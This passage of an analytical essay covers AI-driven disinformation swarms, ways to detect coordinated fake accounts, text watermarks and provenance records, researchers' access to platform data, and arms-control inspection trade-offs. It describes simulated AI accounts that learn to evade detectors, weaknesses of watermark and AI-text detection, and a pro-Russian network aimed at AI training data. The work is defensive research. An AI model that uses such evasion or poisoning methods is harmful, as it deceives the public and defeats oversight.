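Evidence from real campaigns is much less dramatic. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. A study cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025. AI was involved in 147 of them, up from 41 the year before, but EEAS judged that much of the AI material was low quality and got little engagement from real users. Its sample isn't globally representative. It omits some regions and languages, and 88% of the posts it recorded were on X, partly because X's data are easier to obtain.

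Before the 2026 midterm elections, Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined 274,000 posts about six American races. It estimated that about one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. Cyabra sells fake-account detection, so it has little reason to play down the reach of fake accounts.

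Di Marco and colleagues measured how far coordinated accounts spread messages. Accounts that acted alike during Britain's 2019 election had little influence, and some may have belonged to sincere campaigners. In simulations based on real retweet networks, several state-backed operations spread messages at least as well as the same number of accounts chosen for their central position. Some campaigns are therefore well placed to spread a message, but that doesn't mean readers believe it.

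The experiments and the field evidence conflict less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold a conversation, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's post. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, or more than a hundred full-time staff for a year. AI removes most of that work, and the computing is cheap. But China's programme already had hundreds of staff. It lacked a million strangers willing to talk politics with an unknown account for 14 minutes, as any government would. AI may therefore make more difference to small groups than to governments, unless swarms can join communities and earn their trust.

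The threat is still worth taking seriously, because an effect that fades within months can matter if the vote is tomorrow, and a small shift can decide a very close election. Some campaigns also aim to spread distrust or intimidate people, and surveys of voters' opinions would miss much of that. Darren Linvill of Clemson University sees "no chance" that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign, tips the balance in a real political debate, but he thinks it has been more effective at harassing and silencing members of the Chinese diaspora (Associated Press, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026). In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the number and quality of campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question.

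### The case for an international finding

Supporters of having an international body issue findings on disinformation can argue that campaigns cross borders, so no government can deal with them alone. They can add that deception can be defined without taking sides, and that a neutral body's finding would deter governments from running more campaigns. If these claims are true, the body should investigate campaigns and publish its conclusions.

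Disinformation campaigns cross borders. EEAS found targets in more than 100 countries in 2025, and the Burke Institute had operators in Russia, a supposed address in Israel and some German readers, and used American platforms. But governments that share this problem may want incompatible rules. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which countries would curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. A newspaper's true report about corruption could do that. EEAS reports that, at home, Russia has used laws on foreign agents, extremism, treason and terrorism against more than 1,000 people and organisations, and that prosecutors increasingly treat opposition to the war in Ukraine as "justification of terrorism". If such a government helped to define harmful information, the international body could end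 up helping it silence critics.

A 1936 League of Nations convention required its parties to stop broadcasts from their territory that would harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. Germany, Italy and Japan did not join, and the convention had no inspectors.

Freedom of expression is the main obstacle to a neutral definition of deception. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to share information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this right only by law and where necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting national security or other people's reputations. Falsity alone does not remove this protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a man could not be convicted merely for lying about having won a medal. Much misleading political content is also published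 openly. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports that researchers had identified 220 political advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

This objection applies most strongly to rules about what citizens may say. Human rights belong to people, so a treaty could restrict what governments' own agents do without limiting anyone else's speech. But governments often work through contractors, paid influencers and sincere supporters. Investigators would have to prove a connection to a government before the treaty applied, and the EEAS could not attribute 65% of the incidents it recorded in 2025.

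The evidence that exposure deters anyone is weak. Meta linked Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, and researchers found it still active in October 2026. Storm-1516 made fake videos about the 2024 American election and returned for the 2026 midterms. Schroeder and colleagues warn in the swarm paper that some operators may welcome exposure because it also spreads confusion. They propose that regulators base sanctions on verified reports, which might work better than embarrassment. The EEAS similarly wants to target the companies and intermediaries that campaigns depend on.

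The accused states may also help govern the body. Russia and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a large international organisation would probably have both on its board. They could block an investigation or try to cut its budget. If the other members excluded them, the findings would look like one side's accusations. The EEAS documents its methods but already has this problem, because it works for governments that the campaigns target.

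### Judging conduct and leaving truth alone

In the swarm paper, Schroeder and colleagues propose that investigators check whether accounts are authentic and independent, and avoid judging whether their posts are true. The body would then look for conduct such as hidden identity, automation and coordination. This would work well in the Burke Institute case, because investigators could show that people in Russia were posing as someone else, and would not have to decide how sovereign France is.

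A conduct rule would also apply to democracies. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. The body would have to investigate a case like that just as it would a Russian one. This would make the body more credible, but it could lose some of its most likely supporters.

None of the three kinds of conduct is wrong by itself. A dissident may need to hide her name, a weather service may automate its posts, and protesters may coordinate. Schroeder and colleagues accept that requiring real identities could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. A workable rule would therefore need to require a combination of elements, for example that a government's agents, or people it pays, systematically mislead the public about who is speaking. Under such a rule, automation would be treated as evidence of scale rather than as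 an offence.

Such a rule would leave out lies that a government tells openly. About 9.5% of the channels that appeared most often in EEAS's data were official or state-controlled outlets. Some of those channels may reach far more people than a typical fake account. The rule would also leave out misleading advertisements with a named sponsor and politicians who deceive voters under their own names. The swarm paper describes domestic political elites as major drivers of disinformation, so this is a large gap.

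Disinformation spread by real people is a harder problem. An influencer who repeats a false story under her own name is not using a fake identity, although she may be hiding a payment that investigators would need bank records to show. If volunteers knowingly post messages that a party's AI has written for them, there may be no fake account and no payment. Schroeder and colleagues call this "cyborg" propaganda in *Automated Disinformation*. It can make a centrally run campaign look like a popular movement, and a rule about false identities would cover very little of it.

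The rule would also cover campaigns that spread true information. The officers who published the Democratic Party's emails would be in breach even if every email were genuine and voters had good reason to read them. The body could reply that it objects only to the disguise, but the party's supporters would probably treat the finding as proof that the emails were fake.

Voters would have the opposite problem with the October 2026 video. If the body found that Storm-1516 had planted it, voters would know who was behind the accusation against the candidate but not whether it was true. Journalists and fact-checkers would still have to find that out, and the video had about 857,000 views within a day.

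## Detecting disinformation campaigns across borders

To apply a rule about conduct, investigators would have to show that accounts are connected and that the people running them are hiding their identities. Platforms hold the most direct evidence, such as the phone numbers, devices and internet addresses behind each account. Everyone else has to rely on public posts, website and bank records, and whatever platforms and AI companies choose to release.

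### Accounts that act too much alike

Coordination analysis looks for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. Analysts list each account's actions, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, with the time of each, and connect any two accounts that did the same thing. The connection is stronger if the accounts acted close together in time, and weaker if many other accounts did the same. A program then searches the network for tightly connected groups.

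Suppose that accounts A, B and C share links on the same morning, and analysts score the connection between each pair of accounts. For each link that both accounts posted, the analysts start with 1, halve it for every ten minutes between the two posts, and divide the result by one less than the number of accounts that posted the link. They then add up the results for all the links the pair shared.

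| Link | Who posted it | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's main story | 1,001 accounts, including all three | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
| An article on an obscure site | A at 9:00, B at 9:10, C at 9:50 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| Another article on that site | A at 11:00, B at 11:10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The threshold is the strength at which analysts treat a connection as suspicious. They would connect only A and B at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.01 they would also include C, who may just have read the article later. Analysts should set the threshold above the strength that connections between independent accounts normally reach, which they can estimate by randomly shuffling the posts among accounts and recalculating. Even then, chance can produce many false connections on a big platform. A hundred thousand accounts form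 5 billion pairs, so if one innocent pair in a million exceeded the threshold by chance, analysts would wrongly connect 5,000 pairs.

Analysts can reduce this problem by looking for larger groups that are similar in several ways, such as their links and wording. But A and B could still be two volunteers for the same charity who are not deceiving anyone.

Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 detection methods on 26 past campaigns. Methods that looked for a single kind of action failed when a campaign didn't use that action. For example, counting shared reposts did not reveal the Iranian campaigns. A method that combined reposts, hashtags, mentions and links had the best average rank on a measure that rewards large, mostly correct groups. A simpler method that used only mentions came a close second, so the main advantage of combining signals is that investigators don't have to guess which one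 a campaign will use. The combined method tended to find only part of a campaign.

### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Older campaigns often copied and pasted the same posts because writing thousands of different ones took too much work. An AI swarm can write a new message for each account with almost no extra work, which weakens any detection method that relies on finding copied text.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well detectors could identify fake Telegram channels. The researchers collected posts from 195 public channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added invented channels to their copy of the data without posting anything on Telegram. The invented channels mostly commented on the day's news, but also pushed a fictional story written by an AI model. Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could score each detector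 by how often it ranked a fake channel as more suspicious than a real one. A detector that guessed would score 0.5.

A detector of identical text scored a perfect 1.00 when the fake channels copied each other, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when each used its own wording. A detector of synchronised posting fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the channels posted at different times. Shared links were a perfect signal but worked only if the campaign used them.

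Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. Software can convert a post into a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings, even in different languages. This method found every campaign in which each channel pushed the story four times a day, including campaigns split between English and Russian. It did poorly on campaigns that pushed a vague rumour once a day, where on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious was fake.

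To catch eight of the ten fake channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the 195 real ones, or roughly 32 false alarms. It wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect reports from public sources, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but the uneven pattern is plausible because honest channels that relay the same news agencies say similar things. If the body's false alarms fell mainly on one side of a war, it would have trouble convincing that side that it was neutral.

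Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which AI agents played the ordinary channels too. Every detector failed there because the simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as closely as real ones do. Tests in such simulations can therefore be misleading. The result also suggests detection will get harder as more ordinary people use AI to write their posts.

### Judging accounts by what they do

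Behavioural models analyse what an account does rather than the content of its posts. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) treated each Reddit user's history as a series of choices, such as starting a discussion, commenting on one, replying to someone or waiting. Their software estimated how likely the user was to make each choice in a given situation, then compared these estimates with those for known trolls and ordinary users.

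The test covered 12,064 users, including 99 whom Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The best behavioural model scored 94.9 out of 100, compared with 91.2 for a text-based model. The gap was wider when the models were given only a user's first three actions, with a behavioural model scoring 91.4 and the text model 74.2. The trolls often began with several new discussions in quick succession, whereas newcomers usually start by replying to other people.

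This is useful for early warning, but the evidence comes from one operation between 2015 and 2018. The models consistently missed three of the 99 accounts. Those three mostly replied to others, as ordinary users do. In a simulation of hijacked accounts, the behavioural model lost its advantage when the first half of an account's history came from a genuine user.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) used simpler facts, such as an account's age and number of followers. On 2,432 older Twitter accounts, these facts scored 0.977 at separating bots from people, on the same scale as the Telegram test, while features of the text scored 0.830. Making the bots' text look more human lowered the text score but not the account-history score. However, the test was easy because about 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the software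 was partly separating well-known people from obscure accounts. X now sells verification, which makes the badge much weaker evidence.

### Unfamiliar and adaptive accounts

A detector that does well on familiar campaigns may do badly on a new one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested six published detectors on 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had exposed on its platform between 2018 and 2021. They also built simulated accounts that first imitated the campaigns' real accounts and then learned by trial and error to avoid detection. These accounts could choose when to post, whether to write or repost, and which emotion to express.

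The table gives each detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when the detector misses accounts or raises false alarms. Guessing would give about 0.5. The last column shows the simulated accounts that were hardest for most methods to detect.

| What the detector uses | Familiar campaigns | A new state actor | Simulated adaptive accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on each account | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
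| Text | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| How posts spread | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| A few examples from each campaign | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Similar behaviour across accounts | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Networks of accounts, plus text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's own detector | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The text detector did hardly better than guessing when tested on a new state actor, even though nobody in the old data was trying to evade it. It had mostly learned the habits of particular campaigns. Detectors that compared accounts with each other lost less accuracy, probably because the accounts in a campaign have to act together whatever they post.

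Tian and Rizoiu trained a detector against increasingly evasive simulated accounts. It missed 15% of adaptive accounts, while a version trained only on past campaigns missed 43%. But it also flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. If one account in a thousand belonged to a campaign, fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would actually be part of it. Investigators could use such a detector to narrow a search already under way, but not to accuse anyone.

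In the simulation, accounts that learned to seek attention also usually became easier to catch, because they fell into the rapid, emotional reposting typical of older campaigns. An operator may therefore have to choose between reaching people and staying hidden, although accounts first trained to attract attention kept much of that advantage after they learned to hide. Another model predicted how much attention the posts would get, so nobody knows whether real people would have reacted the same way.

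Coordination may also remain detectable when AI agents run a campaign. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which promoted a political candidate. When the ten knew who their teammates were, they formed a denser network, reposted the same content and used more similar messages. They coordinated almost as closely as agents that held regular planning discussions. However, the agents had no instructions to hide their coordination. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements. They propose that platforms continuously monitor for unusual coordination, with public audits, and keep updating their methods.

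High scores on AI-run accounts need the same caution. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports 98% accuracy on the fox8 network and 97.5% on a simulated one, but its training and test accounts came from the same collections. This shows that software can recognise more accounts from a network it was trained on. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) reports lower accuracy, 67 to 81% on three older datasets, for a general-purpose language model asked to identify bots.

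### Recognising AI-made text, images and video

Text detectors look for statistical patterns common in AI writing, such as predictable word choices. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's own tests, it had recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Also in 2023, researchers at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. An international body would constantly face this problem. *Automated Disinformation*, a paper by Schroeder and colleagues on AI swarms in Africa, recommends that researchers test detectors separately for each language and dialect, with help from local speakers.

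The Telegram study seems more favourable. Simple software scored 0.96 at separating AI-written posts from real posts by the same channels. But it also scored 0.66 at separating real posts from different months, so it was partly detecting changes in the news. It was also trained on many examples from the one AI model involved, which investigators of a new campaign might not have.

Even a perfect text detector would be of limited use, because many people legitimately write with AI and the detector would not identify who is behind a message. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, points out that real people can post centrally written AI text from their own accounts.

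Detectors of fake images and video look for errors in lighting or lip movement, or for faint patterns that a particular generator leaves in its output. They often miss fakes from newer generators, and platforms blur the patterns when they compress files. Leading open-source detectors did worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people encountered online in 2024, than on older tests. Their scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

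### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to its model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key splits the possible next tokens in half at each step, and the model chooses from the favoured half more often than it otherwise would. Ordinary text uses favoured tokens about half the time. If 150 of the 200 tokens in a text are favoured, the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in a billion. If 15 of the 20 tokens in a short post are favoured, the proportion is the same, but the odds are about one in 48. On a large platform, far too many unwatermarked posts would reach that proportion by chance for investigators to rely on it. They could get a longer sample by combining ten posts from one account, provided the same watermarked model wrote them all.

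A watermark can only identify text from companies that add one, and heavy editing or translation weakens it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. The body would also need each company's key or its help, because campaign operators could also use a public detection tool. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, but a foreign intelligence agency with its own model is unlikely to comply.

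A provenance record is signed data about a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. A camera, for example, can calculate a hash of a photograph and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the photograph and whether it has changed since. C2PA, an industry coalition, maintains the most widely used standard.

Provenance records often disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a platform. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, in a description that few would open. Signatures can also be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled its cameras' signing certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign an image that it had not authenticated.

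Most genuine files have no provenance record, so a missing one is weak evidence of forgery. The records are more useful to honest publishers. An election commission, for example, could sign its announcements so that voters could recognise a forged one. But a record that identifies the person who made a video could endanger someone who films police violence, so signing has to remain optional.

### Domains, servers and payments

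Many campaigns run websites, which leave better evidence than posts do. Two sites may share a server, a security certificate or a web analytics account number. Similar articles can be a coincidence, but unrelated owners rarely use the same analytics account.

In February 2024, Viginum, the French government's unit for detecting foreign digital interference, used technical traces of this kind to connect 193 websites that spread pro-Russian articles. It later linked them to a web company in Crimea. Schroeder and colleagues suggest in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that this network, known as Pravda, aims its articles mainly at the programs that collect training data for AI models. Its hundreds of sites carry duplicate articles and attract few human readers. Measures of human engagement would therefore not fully capture the network's purpose.

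These traces can also mislead, because one server may host thousands of unrelated sites. Since European privacy rules took effect in 2018, public registers have hidden the names of most domain owners, and the registrar itself may have only a false name. Getting the payment details behind a domain usually requires a court order in the registrar's country.

Payments can reveal campaigns that use no fake accounts. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that paid well-known American commentators. Several commentators said the company had deceived them about its backers. They posted under their own names, so software that looks for false or synchronised accounts would have found nothing. Bank records were essential, and an international body, unlike a prosecutor, cannot demand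 them.

Tracing payments can also complicate an accusation. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court cancelled the first round of the presidential election, in which the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly come first. Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had suddenly become very active, and suggested a foreign state was involved. Two weeks later the news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced payments for one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. The party said someone had diverted its campaign. Neither claim rules out Russian involvement, but the accounts' behaviour alone would not have revealed the party's payments.

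### What AI companies can see

An AI company can see what a customer asked its model to write, then search public platforms for the result. This may reveal a campaign's aims, which outsiders can barely see. When a Chinese user asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports, the reports gave OpenAI an account of a campaign's staff, targets and tactics that no analysis of posts could have provided.

But OpenAI saw only the work that this one user brought to ChatGPT. Companies also decide which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company would report a campaign by its own government or a large customer. Outsiders usually cannot read the conversations either, so they have to trust the company's description.

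An AI company often doesn't know which accounts posted the text it generated for a customer, and the social media platform, which has the accounts' login records, doesn't know who drafted the posts. By comparing records, the two could connect the customer to a set of accounts, with fairly independent evidence from each side. The international body could arrange such comparisons, though privacy law would limit what each company could hand over.

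### Who really took part

Researchers need ground truth, meaning campaigns whose member accounts are known, to train detectors and measure their errors. They rarely have it. Most rely on accounts that a platform has removed and named as part of a campaign. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) counts more than 141 datasets from 21 countries that Twitter released. Twitter stopped publishing them after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) supplemented the data on 26 of these campaigns with ordinary accounts for comparison, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) still uses the same 26.

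These labels only cover campaigns that somebody caught. A detector that recognises all of them may just repeat the platform's methods, and nobody can calculate how many hidden campaigns it misses. The labels may also be wrong. Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of state influence in posts from the three accounts their models missed. Reddit may have mislabelled those accounts, or it may have had private evidence such as internet addresses. Of the 944 accounts that Reddit named, only 99 had enough visible activity to study.

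Antonakaki and Ioannidis solved the labelling problem by planting an invented campaign in real data, but their fake channels had two weeks of history, whereas real operators can spend years building an audience. When the researchers let simulated channels react to the campaign, some ordinary ones repeated its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them. Investigators could easily mistake people persuaded by a campaign for its members.

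The body should test its methods on past campaigns and on campaigns planted as tests, and publish how often they raise false alarms in each language and political community. Otherwise an accused government could reasonably ask how often the methods are wrong, and the body would have no good answer.

### What platforms let outsiders see

Researchers have lost much of their access to platform data since 2023. Twitter ended free access that year and asked for tens of thousands of dollars a month for large amounts of data. Reddit restricted Pushshift, the archive that supplied the posts for the study of Russian trolls. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds more data in some respects, but most journalists do not qualify to use it.

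By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, study public data without undue delay. These platforms, which face the Act's strictest duties, must also publish a searchable archive of advertisements.

Since October 2025, researchers can also apply for non-public data. They apply to a national regulator, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, often Ireland, makes the final decision. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide. The platform may then ask for changes to the request if it lacks the data or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.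 This process may be fast enough for a study, but the data would arrive far too late to be used during an election.

Enforcement has also been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. In December, more than two years after the rules began to apply to X, it fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and barring them from collecting public posts with their own software.

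The act would help the body only indirectly. Data requests must concern risks within the EU, so researchers might get no data on a campaign aimed at Kenya or the Philippines, even if it used the same accounts as one aimed at the EU. The body itself probably wouldn't count as a research organisation, because it would be an inspectorate that accuses governments. It would have to rely on universities' published work or persuade the EU to change the law.

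Private messages are a much larger gap. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt them so that even the companies can't read them. Fact-checkers in Brazil and India run tip lines where people can forward suspicious messages. From these they can learn which rumours exist but not how many people have seen them, since only people with doubts are likely to write in. Anyone can read Telegram's public channels, which made the study of 195 channels possible, but its private groups are closed. Telegram reported 41 million EU users in early 2024, just below the level at which the strictest duties apply.

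### Sharing findings and naming a state

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, records each incident in a standard format that lists the targets, channels and techniques, so analysts elsewhere can compare it with their own cases. Since 2019 a Rapid Alert System has let the EU's institutions and member states exchange warnings, though each government decides what to share.

Viginum, founded in 2021, works from publicly accessible data under limits set by decree. It looks for four things: a threat to France's fundamental interests, plainly false or misleading content, large-scale artificial or automated distribution, and the involvement of a foreign actor. The second criterion requires Viginum to judge whether content is true as well as how actors behave. Viginum publishes technical evidence, and ministers decide whether to accuse another government.

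The G7 created its Rapid Response Mechanism at its 2018 summit in Canada, and Canadian diplomats coordinate it. Members exchange analysis and can respond together, but the mechanism has no inspectors and cannot demand data. Canada's own team publishes some findings, and in October 2023 it linked China to a Spamouflage campaign against dozens of Canadian members of parliament.

These units have no common standard of proof. The EEAS separates official and state-controlled channels, whose ownership is usually clear, from state-linked channels, where it has evidence of a hidden connection. It calls a channel state-aligned if the channel behaves like part of a state's network but the evidence of a link is insufficient. The distinction is sensible, but readers can easily take "aligned with Russia" to mean "controlled by Russia". As with cyberattacks, the strongest evidence may come from spies who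 cannot publish it. That evidence may become scarcer, because in 2025 the United States closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation and the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

The Doppelganger campaign shows how long the work can take even when several countries cooperate. In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit in Brussels, exposed websites that imitated newspapers such as Der Spiegel and the Guardian. In December Meta named two Russian companies as the operators. France publicly accused Russia in June 2023, using Viginum's work, and the EU sanctioned the companies in July. Internal documents from one of them, which described the campaign's plans and its dealings with the Kremlin, became public only in September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains.

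The investigators showed that the sites were connected about two years before the public could read that evidence of the Kremlin's role. The body could likewise publish first that sites or accounts are connected, then who runs them, and finally whether a government directs the operators. It could sometimes reach the first conclusion within days, while voters can still use it. The last may take years, and for most campaigns the body would probably never have enough evidence to reach it.

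## Why states admit or refuse inspectors

Nearly every method described so far works better when a government admits inspectors. Many governments refuse, and whether they are honest or cheating, they may do so because inspectors see more than what they came to check.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and no expert had calculated either, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

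### The secrecy trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem with one state that might arm secretly and another that wants to be sure it does not. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building its own weapons than by keeping the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not agree to inspections.

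The first condition is a simple inequality, if we ignore the model's discount for future gains. A state stays honest if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the weapon is worth compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the work.

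With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, monitors need at least a 33% chance of catching the work if the weapon is worth 50, and at least 89% if it is worth 100. If any access good enough for a 60% chance of catching the work would also show the other side where to strike, a deal is possible on the first weapon but not on the second.

In the model, if inspections exposed nothing else of value, the two sides could always reach a deal without trusting each other, however tempting the weapon, because inspectors could go everywhere. But the model favours inspectors by assuming that they never raise false alarms and that the other side always responds when it catches a cheat. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, disputes the second assumption, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.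 The INF Treaty is a partial example, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but left only in 2019.

Iraq is an example of the harm this trade-off can do. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. The body should therefore be careful about what it infers from a refusal, which is very weak evidence of guilt if honest and dishonest governments refuse about equally often.

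### When the software is the secret

The trade-off is worse when inspectors have to look closely and when other secrets are kept in the same place. In Coe and Vaynman's comparison, a ban on producing nuclear material would require visits to a few large plants that work slowly, while a ban on turning existing material into bombs would require visits to many military bases, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing.

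Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than missiles without exposing military secrets. An inspector can count missiles without learning how they are guided. But to check whether a drone can choose its own targets, an inspector would have to examine software that also shows what the drone recognises as a tank, and so how to disguise one.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests regulating what outsiders can see instead of the software. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones would make inspection much easier, but it has little chance at present because armies would have to give up the piloted drones that Russia and Ukraine now use in enormous numbers.

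Large training runs are a milder case because inspectors can observe chips and power lines without examining the software. Even so, one data centre may serve a company's customers, its researchers, the army and the intelligence services. Daley points out that an inspector checking a training limit could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

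With disinformation, the body could often avoid the accused state's secrets until it tried to prove that a government gave the orders.

### Showing inspectors less

The simplest remedy is to delay inspection, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, where inspectors open sealed records of attacks months later. Delay works for past events but not for software that the army still uses.

Another approach is to give inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on equipment that would measure a sealed container of nuclear material and show only a green or a red light. This was meant to let inspectors confirm that the container held weapons material without learning the weapon's design. The project ended in 2002, and no inspections followed.

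For AI, the equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, a data centre could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls filterability. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether the methods would work against a state.

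A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal secrets. One answer reveals at most one bit of information, but daily answers reveal up to 365 bits a year, enough to show when a laboratory starts and stops its training runs. An adversary could combine those dates with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. It could also store the answers and analyse them years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to guess what future software will be able to infer. A reported violation is also hard to investigate, because if the equipment is faulty, the accused state may be able to clear itself only by revealing the secrets that the yes-or-no answers were meant to protect.

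The inspected state may also worry that the inspectors' equipment will be used to spy, while inspectors worry that equipment supplied by the host will give false readings. One solution is for inspectors to bring several identical devices and let the host choose one to use and another to take apart. This is fairly convincing for a simple radiation detector, but a hidden change is much harder to find in an advanced chip with billions of parts. Equipment that both sides trust for AI inspections would therefore probably have to use older, simpler chips. Buying from a neutral country would be only limited help, because so few companies make the most advanced chips.

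Daley expects a self-reinforcing cycle to hinder these remedies. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

### Two centuries of agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked. It uses a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

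One of those two was New START, which expired in February 2026. By then its inspectors had been absent for almost six years. Washington and Moscow have not agreed on a successor and are not close to doing so. The previous treaty also lapsed before its replacement was ready, leaving a 14-month gap from December 2009, but the two governments were then close to a new agreement.

These counts are rough. Wan and colleagues produced them at a two-day research event, and they list the SALT agreements, which had no inspectors, among those with independent inspection. Counting new agreements also gives a small pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of the IAEA's Additional Protocols came into force after 2000, so nuclear inspectors were gaining powers in the decade for which the count is zero.

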